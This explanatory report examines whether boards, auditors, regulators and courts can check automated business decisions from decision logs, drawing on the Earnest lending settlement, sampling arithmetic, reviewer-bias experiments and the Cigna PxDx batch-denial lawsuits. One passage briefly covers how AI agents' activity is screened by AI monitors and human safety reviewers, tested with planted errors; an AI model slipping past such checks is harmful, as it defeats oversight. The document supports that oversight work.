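# Human oversight of AI decision logs: whether boards and regulators can audit automated business decisions

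## What a decision log is and who is meant to check it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that staff once made case by case, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or shortlist a job applicant. Some systems apply fixed rules that people wrote, while others use statistical models trained on past cases. Companies have recently begun to give this work to AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and act in other systems, for example by sending payments or changing records. The organisation that uses a system in its own business is the deployer and the one that built it is the provider, though one company can be both.

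A decision log is the stored record of automated decisions, including each decision's inputs, output and time, the version of the system and rules that produced it, and anything a person did in response. Under law and company policy, people are still expected to oversee these decisions and answer for them. When a system makes thousands of decisions a day, nobody can watch them all. Boards, auditors, regulators and courts therefore have to work largely from the log, and what they can learn depends on what the deployer chose to store.

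### One refusal at a student lender

Earnest Operations, an American company that makes and refinances private student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The court filing behind the settlement, the Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the lending process in unusual detail. The filing is the state's account, and Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing.

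An application passed through up to three stages: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, fixed thresholds that an applicant had to meet to be eligible. Until 30 June 2023, one such rule disqualified anyone without at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application and with no assessment of their ability to repay. Models gave applicants scores, which served as recommendations on whether to lend and at what interest rate.

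When a lender refuses an application because of its score, US law obliges it to tell the applicant why. An employee who refused an application by hand picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu in Earnest's database. At various times the menu lacked factors that the models weighed, such as the rank of the applicant's school or the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another from the menu. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model produced nothing specific, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, without being able to see how that model worked. Someone who opened the file a year later could not tell from the entry whether the recorded reason was the true one.

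Human interventions were even less well documented. Written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. But until 2018, underwriters could in fact override the models on both approval and price, and Earnest had no practice for recording when they did. The Attorney General's evidence of underwriters' doubts and biases came from internal messages.

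Federal law would not have filled all of these gaps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule on credit records, *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, requires a lender to keep the application, the recorded information it used, the notice to the applicant and the stated reasons for 25 months in most consumer cases. If a lender's computer system decides mechanically from the items typed into it, the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, lets the lender keep those items and discard the rest of the application. Neither text mentions the model version or the cut-off in force at the time of the decision.

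The settlement now requires Earnest to keep much more for each application: the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the outcome, the price offered and, for loans it made, the repayment history. Earnest must keep documentation of each decision, including those made by human underwriters, for four years. It must also keep a separate inventory of every model and knockout rule, with the dates each was active. With both sets of records, an examiner could trace a refusal on a given day to the rule or model behind it.

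Open Provenance, a demonstration site with an invented lender, shows how much a log can record. It stores one automated loan approval with the source and time of each piece of outside data, the figures the system calculated and a list of the data it excluded. A user can rerun the decision with a different home-ownership status to see whether the result changes. But the applicant's job title and address appear both among the data the lender considered and among the data it excluded, so an auditor would have to ask somebody which was right.

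### Four kinds of checking

People often use "review", "monitoring" and "audit" interchangeably. The differences matter because people can answer only certain questions with each kind of check.

A case review is a person's check of one decision, before or after it takes effect. It can establish whether a lender should have refused a particular applicant, but it is poor at finding patterns. Until September 2017, one Earnest model used the average loan default rate of the applicant's college, and the Attorney General alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. A reviewer could have read any number of individual files, found each refusal consistent with the company's policy, and missed such a pattern.

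Continuous monitoring tracks the system as a whole while it runs, usually through totals and alerts. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, describes it as evaluating how far a model performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Monitoring would catch a refusal rate that doubles after a software update, but it may miss a model that was unfair from the start, since the people who run the model also decide what counts as expected. Somebody also has to act on the alerts. Walker and Fallon Smith, an internal auditor and the founder of an AI firm, argue that "continuous monitoring" without specific triggers for human intervention is not real oversight.

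In an audit, someone independent of those who run the system examines it against stated criteria and reports a finding. An audit can establish whether the system and the controls around it met a standard over a given period. Auditors commonly work from a sample of the log. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives 10% as an example sampling rate. It also says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes, which allows auditors to find wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.

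An audit's result depends largely on the criteria used. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, since 21 July 2026 the federal credit rule has no longer covered practices that are neutral on their face but fall harder on one group. An auditor who tested the college default rate against that rule today could pass a model that would have failed a year earlier on the same log.

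An investigation after harm works backwards from a bad outcome to its cause. In one Austrian case, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, received a confirmation, and was then refused within about a minute. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the refusal, according to Datenschutz-Notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the authority barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions of this kind without consent.

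Reconstructing a decision is harder when the evidence is in many places. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what happened, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were live at the time, and who approved them. In many companies, they write, that information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. They propose an audit trail, a dated record of changes and approvals in which later alterations can be detected. It would complement a decision log, which may show what a system did but not who approved the system's use.

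### Who sees what

Few of the people responsible for checking automated decisions ever see the log itself. The work of checking is usually divided roughly as follows.

| Who | Their part | What they normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writers | Set the rules, thresholds and aims of the system | Test results and totals, such as approval rates |
| Operating staff | Run the system and handle the cases it passes to them | Single records on a screen, and alerts |
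| Internal auditors | Test the controls and report to the board | Samples of the log, policies, test reports |
| Board and its audit committee | Set the framework and oversee the controls | A summary, often quarterly |
| Outside auditors | Examine the system under a contract or a law | Whatever the contract or law opens to them |
| Regulators | Enforce the law | Company reports, and raw records on request |
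| Courts | Decide disputes | The evidence that the parties produce |
| Person affected | Applies, complains, appeals | A notice of the decision, sometimes with reasons |

Internal auditors work at a level between the single record and the summary. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls them the third line in its *Statements of Position*, updated in July 2026. Business units and risk staff manage the risks, and internal audit gives the board an independent view of how well they do it. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, internal audit generally evaluates whether models are built and validated rigorously, and leaves the building and validation to others. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that companies seldom share internal audit results with outsiders, which is one reason the public has little trust in those results. The paper also lists poor logging as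 an obstacle to auditing AI.

A board sees the least detail but has the widest responsibility. The EDPS checklist suggests reporting to management how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. Walker and Fallon Smith suggest that directors ask how many decisions the system makes each day, how many of them a person reviews, and what happens when there are more cases than reviewers can handle. These are good questions that a director can ask without technical training. The consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the 2026 guidance from US bank regulators dropped explicit expectations of boards. The guidance is not enforceable in itself and does not cover generative AI, AI agents or simple fixed rules. A bank's version of the green-card rule would therefore fall outside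 it, although fair lending law would still apply.

Regulators can usually see much more than a board does if they ask. Earnest, for example, must send the Attorney General annual reports for three years after its first compliance report and provide raw data on Massachusetts customers on request.

The person affected by a decision has the narrowest view of it. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an American lender that refuses credit must give the actual principal reasons but need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. European law goes further. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it used an algorithm to refuse credit card applicants with good credit standing and failed to explain the refusals adequately when they asked, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection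 and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025). An EU consumer credit directive adopted in October 2023 also requires member states to give consumers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, according to a European Parliament summary. National rules under the directive are due to apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

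### Approving, stepping in and setting the rules

"Human intervention" can mean several things, depending on where in the process people act. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In a second arrangement, the system decides ordinary cases and staff handle the exceptions. The CFPB commentary describes a lender whose scoring system decides the clear cases and leaves a "gray band" in the middle for a person to judge. In a third, people set only the rules and the system applies them to everyone, as with Earnest's green-card rule.

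The value of having a person approve each decision depends on how carefully that person reviews it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. If a log stores only a name and the word "approved", an auditor cannot tell whether the person reviewed the decision carefully or accepted the output for that reason.

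A different problem arises when people set only the rules. At Earnest, software rejected applicants without a green card by applying a rule that some people had written and others had kept in use. Company policy required that the compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair lending policy, but according to the Attorney General, no employee ever sent one. The people who were responsible on paper may never have looked at what the software was doing.

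Three questions apply to any company that automates business decisions: whether people can review that many decisions, whether an outsider can reconstruct them from the records, and who is accountable for them.

The Earnest settlement gives neither the number of applications nor the time an underwriter spent on each, so the first question has no public answer. On the second, the state's investigators could reconstruct the stages and the rules, but the company had kept no systematic record of its underwriters' overrides. As for who is accountable, the company paid, and the agreement releases its officers and employees from any civil claim by the Attorney General over the same conduct.

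## How many decisions people can check and how many errors they catch

Suppose a lender's software decides a million applications a month and a person needs two minutes to check each decision. Checking them all would take about 33,300 hours a month, which is the work of about 208 full-time reviewers at 160 hours each. Two minutes is not long for a loan file, but reviewers can go much faster if no one limits their speed. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each case, and at that rate about two reviewers could get through all million applications.

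A company cannot use a system's accuracy alone to work out how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At a million decisions a month, the difference is 96,000 reviews, or the work of 20 full-time reviewers.

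Few companies will pay for review on this scale. They can check a random sample instead, or use software to pick out the cases that people should read.

### What a sample can find

Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. A randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a sample of n contains at least one wrong decision is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

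If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p. So if one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the lender needs to read about 3,000 cases, which takes 100 hours, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the same rule to show that certifying a defect rate below 4.5% in drafts takes about 67 audits in a row without a defect.

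This assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they read. If they recognise only a fraction d of them, they will find errors in about p × d of the sampled decisions, so they need a correspondingly larger sample.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed if reviewers recognise every error | Cases needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 (10 hours) | 600 (20 hours) |
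| 0.1% | 3,000 (100 hours) | 6,000 (200 hours) |
| 0.01% | 30,000 (1,000 hours) | 60,000 (2,000 hours) |

A sample of 3,000 works about as well for ten million decisions as for one million, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example, which would mean 100,000 reviews for this lender, far more than it needs to find out whether something is wrong. A firm that makes 1,000 decisions a month would review 100, and if one of the 1,000 was wrong, it would have only a one in ten chance of picking it.

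If all 3,000 decisions are right, the lender can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions that month. If the reviewers find three errors, the best estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 200 to 2,900 wrong decisions. Directors who see only "0.1%" in a quarterly summary will overestimate how precisely the error rate is known.

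An overall sample can miss a problem that affects one group. Suppose 20,000 of the million applicants have foreign credit histories, and the software gets 1% of their cases wrong and everyone else's right. A random sample of 3,000 applicants will include about 60 from this group and has only a 45% chance of including any of the 200 wrong decisions. Drawing 300 cases from that group alone raises the chance to 95%. The lender needs a separate sample for each group, product or language it wants to check. With ten groups and an error rate of 0.1%, it needs about 30,000 cases in total to have the same 95% chance in each group. It can draw these samples only if the log records which group each case belongs to.

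Sampling does little for people whose cases are not in the sample. If 1,000 of the million decisions are wrong, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them, and correcting those leaves about 997 applicants with the wrong answer. If a reviewer traces the three errors to one faulty rule, staff can use a good log to find and reopen every decision made under that version of the rule. They cannot do this for a statistical model's scattered misjudgements, which may have no common feature to search for.

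### Letting software choose the cases

A screening tool checks every decision and flags those that look wrong. Assume again that 0.1% of the million decisions are bad, and that the tool catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. It flags 900 bad decisions and 9,990 good ones, and misses 100 bad ones. People then review the 10,890 flagged cases in about 363 hours, so the lender needs between two and three full-time reviewers instead of 208.

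Only about one flag in twelve is a real error, because good decisions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1 and even a low false alarm rate produces many false flags. The 100 missed errors are much harder to find because they are spread among 989,110 unflagged decisions, or about one in every 9,900. By the 3/p rule, a reviewer would have to read nearly 30,000 of these decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That would take almost 1,000 hours, nearly three times as long as reading everything the tool flagged. A company that reads only the flags will not know how many errors got through.

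A detection rate of 90% may also be optimistic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers, and the checker found 60% of them. At that rate, it would miss 400 of the lender's 1,000 bad decisions. It raised few false alarms on another set of 60 papers, where people confirmed 263 of its 316 flags. But those papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. When only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a checker has far more chances to flag a good decision by mistake.

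Running several tools helps only if they miss different things. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted in research papers. Every AI system missed the same seven, and all of them had trouble with errors of omission.

The people who check an AI tool's flags matter about as much as the tool. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the checking of payments in the main US food aid programme. Its baseline assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. If either rate falls to 60% while the other stays at 80%, 17 jurisdictions reach their target by relying on flags alone. If ordinary review of unflagged cases continues alongside the AI, 25 reach it with the lower AI rate and 24 with the lower reviewer rate. These rates are assumed, but the results are a good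 reason to keep reviewing some of the decisions that the tool doesn't flag.

So far the lender's reviewers have recognised all 900 bad decisions that the tool flagged. Experiments suggest that real reviewers would not.

### The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment.

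The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes earlier that year adding up sets of four numbers. They had also played a game in which they borrowed 100 units of play money, saw it grow to 300 and decided how much to pay back. The recruiters' task was to hire people who had done many sums, and the bankers' was to lend to people who had paid back a lot. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, knowing each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

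Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. It favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The screen showed an overall grade and one for each characteristic, so anyone using the generic model could see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

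The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals who worked without a model tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the German professionals' bias against Italians. The generic model pushed choices away from women and Italians, and male professionals who used it went from favouring women to favouring men.

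Neither model improved the quality of the choices. Bankers who worked alone chose applicants who had paid back 109.1 units on average, no better than picking at random. With the generic model, the average was 109.8, but it would have been 119.8 if they had followed the model's advice. Recruiters with the generic model chose people who had done 59.9 sums on average, but following its advice would have raised this to 64.8.

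These professionals often overrode the machine and gained nothing from it, whereas worries about human oversight usually concern rubber-stamping. The conference version of the research, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not as automation bias. The high override rate went together with poor choices and continued discrimination, although in a decision log it looks like a sign of active oversight. An auditor would have to compare the outcomes of overridden and accepted cases.

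Reviewers' own accounts may not show how much they rely on the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no relation between how much the professionals said they had relied on the AI and how often they had followed it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

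The experiment measured choices between two applicants, so it does not show how often people detect wrong decisions. Recruiters are not skilled at predicting how many sums a stranger can do, and the professionals got no feedback to learn from. Some participants questioned the choice of characteristics and how the screen presented the advice. The researchers also did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so following the advice may look more profitable here than it would be with new applicants. Still, the result counts against assuming that an experienced person will notice and correct a biased recommendation, even after a warning.

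### What reviewers miss

Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. They also gave an example of successful oversight, in which child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

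Some of the older findings may reflect the participants more than oversight itself. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. When experts did tasks close to their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. Expertise does not always prevent it, though, as the EDPS's example of the radiologists showed.

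Whether people catch an error depends heavily on how visible it is. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an AI agent wrote the code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence that did. Most bad business decisions are also silent errors, such as a wrongly refused loan that looks the same in the log as a correct refusal.

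Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users and heard that people check less when they are in a hurry or when the system has done well so far. One said that under time pressure "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." These are people's own accounts, and the team did not measure how many more errors people miss when deadlines are tighter.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work. Many review screens create the same problem by letting reviewers approve a decision with one click but requiring a written justification to override it. An auditor can check for this without reading any cases.

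Few experiments measure what share of errors professionals catch when doing their own jobs. In one such study, Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. If the lender's reviewers caught only a quarter, the sample would have to grow from 3,000 to 12,000, and reading it would take 400 hours.

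People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. The usual remedy, asking several people and taking the majority view, made this worse. If each reviewer catches a cancerous cell with probability r, a majority of three catches it with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is higher than r only when r is above one half. With r at 48.9%, a majority of three catches 48.4% of the cancerous cells, and larger groups catch even fewer.

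Bad decisions are similarly rare among the lender's flagged cases, at 8.3%. If the lender's reviewers also missed 51.1% of them, they would correct 440 of the 900 flagged bad decisions and miss 460. The tool did not flag another 100, so 560 of the original 1,000 bad decisions would stand. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because judging a cell image is different from reading a loan file.

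Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. But in one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that pace, the lender would need 469 reviewers to read every decision.

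### Measuring the reviewers with planted cases

A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting decisions it knows to be wrong. If a lender plants 200 and the reviewers spot 100, their detection rate is about 50%, give or take seven percentage points. Reviewing the planted decisions takes less than seven hours. The lender can then use the detection rate to adjust its other error counts. If reviewers find three errors in a sample, for example, it probably contained about six.

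*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that planted errors measure detection of the planted types, "not of errors no one thought to seed". Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the detection rate too high. And because planted errors alone do not measure false alarms, a reviewer who rejected every decision would get a perfect score. The lender should therefore also count how often reviewers reject good decisions.

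Such tests seem to be rare even where the stakes are high. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and nobody has published a planted-error test of the people who do that reviewing. Outside testers have run such tests on the AI monitors that screen the activity first. The paper proposes testing the monitors and reviewers together, by counting the planted errors that neither finds. If the lender's tool flags 90% of errors and its reviewers recognise half of those, together they catch 45%, which the board could not tell from either figure alone.

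### Do incentives, training and better screens help?

Researchers have tested paying reviewers for accuracy, training them and giving them better tools, with mixed results.

Bonuses did little to improve accuracy in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People who rated items without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bonuses did not help people with AI assistance either, although unassisted raters with a bonus did better on the items the AI model had got wrong. The design of the reward seems to matter. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), dynamic incentives reduced people's reliance on AI advice and improved the results, while static ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance.

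*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than working it out alone. An explanation that points to the payslip behind an income figure would meet that condition, but a list of weighted factors probably would not. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but they then do the whole task themselves, so the company loses much of the time it hoped to save.

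In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. Some later switched to looking for tests the AI was likely to have graded wrongly, such as those with zero or full marks. Training could teach this skill, but the workshops did not measure whether it helped people find more errors.

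Better displays have mostly saved time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a display that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the display by its reviewers' opinions would conclude that oversight had improved, even if their accuracy had not.

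A more specialised tool did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers check each case against a list of requirements, such as that the defendant agreed to the debt. An AI assistant improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by over 25%. If reviewing the lender's million decisions took 25% less time, it would still need 156 full-time reviewers.

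The largest measured improvement came from changing how people practise and answer. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of an app where people compete to label medical images. One in five of the cells they had to judge was cancerous. The app also showed them test images with known answers and told them after each one whether they had been right. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer cancers among the other images but raised more false alarms.

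The team also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. It averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average for their shared tendency to guess too low, which it could estimate from the test images. Groups of nine missed about 9% of the cancerous cells with this method, compared with 28% when they answered yes or no, and raised false alarms on only about 3% of the healthy ones. A lender that copied this would need nine people to read each of its 10,890 flagged cases, which would take about 3,270 hours a month, or some 20 full-time reviewers. That is nine times the work the screening tool was supposed to leave, though it could be worth the expense for serious decisions.

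It is unclear how well these effects would hold up over months of office work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. A company that buys a new review screen or starts a bonus scheme would benefit from planting test cases before and after the change.

### NIST on scaling human review

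For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research. The report describes problems raised in the papers and workshops about how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It does not measure detection rates or recommend a number of reviewers.

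It lists "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" as a separate barrier. When a company adds users and locations, the number of decisions grows immediately, but reviewers take time to hire and train. Workshop participants mentioned the extra cost of keeping a human in the loop and the difficulty of finding qualified people, and said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that people monitoring AI systems live cannot keep up with the systems' speed and complexity.

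The obvious response is to hand more of the work to software, and the report does not settle how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which still relied mainly on human evaluation.

Rao and colleagues raise another problem that more staff would not solve. Reviewers can count errors only if they know the right answer, and for systems in use that answer is often late, expensive or unavailable. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so for many refusals a two-minute review can establish only whether the software followed the lender's policy.

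## Health insurers: doctors who signed off denials in bulk

Many US states require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In principle, this keeps a human in the loop, because no refusal takes effect until a doctor approves it. Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the country's largest health insurers, are defending lawsuits over whether doctors really made these decisions. Neither case has reached trial. The courts have decided which legal claims can go ahead and which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, but not whether either company did anything wrong.

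### How Cigna's doctors approved denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". They relied on internal documents and former employees, some of them unnamed.

Before an insurer refuses a claim, a nurse usually screens it and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides. This review can cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without review. In 2010 it brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to look for savings. His team drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which Cigna would cover each one.

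When a claim arrived after treatment, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If the pair was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. According to Muney and former Cigna doctors, the director signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of the doctors said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

In form, a doctor approved each PxDx denial, but the system worked much more like a fixed rule, and the choice of what to put on the list mattered more than the signatures. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been covering without any review. A company presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. After Cigna added the test, a doctor who looked at one of these denials could confirm that the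 codes did not match, but Cigna officials had already decided the outcome for thousands of patients.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At two minutes each, the same claims would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 31 doctors working full-time for both months. Some claims may have been reviewed carefully, but there cannot have been many, because spending two minutes each on 3,000 claims, 1% of the total, would have used up the entire 100 hours.

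Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month and 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent all 320 working hours in those two months on these claims, she could have averaged at most 9.5 seconds on each. An auditor could make this calculation knowing only the director's name and the number of claims she denied in that period.

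Former doctors told the reporters that the scorecard figures were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures. The reporters could not determine how many claims PxDx had approved, so the share it denied is unknown.

### Cigna's account

Cigna told the reporters that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether the patient receives care.

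The company gave a fuller account in its motion to dismiss the Californian lawsuit *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (Cigna, 2024). It called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits that followed had misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. Cigna said that PxDx checks whether a patient's plan covers the treatment, and that this is an ordinary part of running a health plan. It quoted the article's summary of Muney's view, that PxDx let Cigna "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". It added that other insurers have similar systems and that patients get a letter explaining why Cigna denied the claim. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not identified any term in their plans that made a denial wrong or ruled out a process like PxDx.

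Much of this addresses whether the denials were correct under the plan, but the reporters had asked whether doctors reviewed the claims. A denial can be right without a doctor's review or wrong despite one. The motion describes the process but gives no figure for how long Cigna's doctors spend on a claim.

In its May 2025 answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to help pay for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Medical necessity normally calls for a doctor's judgement. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, also automatically checks for wrongly coded claims, but ProPublica notes that this check does not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna also admits that it denied some services for two of the plaintiffs after a PxDx review.

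Cigna denies that its doctors signed off denials in batches. It also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", without giving a reason. In the usual technical sense, any fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm. Cigna may want to stop the court from associating PxDx with artificial intelligence, but this is a guess.

### The March 2025 ruling

Cigna's records helped it against some of the plaintiffs. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, believed that PxDx had rejected her claims for two ultrasound scans, but Cigna produced forms with a code for a service that her plan did not cover. Its forms for a second plaintiff, Cristina Thornhill, indicated that it had closed her claim after not receiving medical records it had requested. Because Cigna had stored a reason for each refusal, it could argue that these claims had never gone through PxDx, although the evidence came from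 its own files and one of its own doctors.

In March 2025 the court dismissed all claims by these two women and a third plaintiff. It also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. The remaining plaintiffs could still seek other relief under ERISA and pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law.

By August 2026 the case had two plaintiffs left, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class of patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

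### What review times can prove

The published evidence on PxDx consists of monthly totals and an average. A log with the time of every signature would be stronger evidence, because an auditor could see whether one click had signed 50 denials in the same second and which claims, if any, a doctor had stopped to study. Long review times would prove less than short ones, because a doctor who knows they are being timed can leave a claim on the screen and do something else. A record of whether the doctor opened the patient's file would also help, since a doctor who never opened it cannot have reviewed it, although opening it doesn't prove that the doctor read it.

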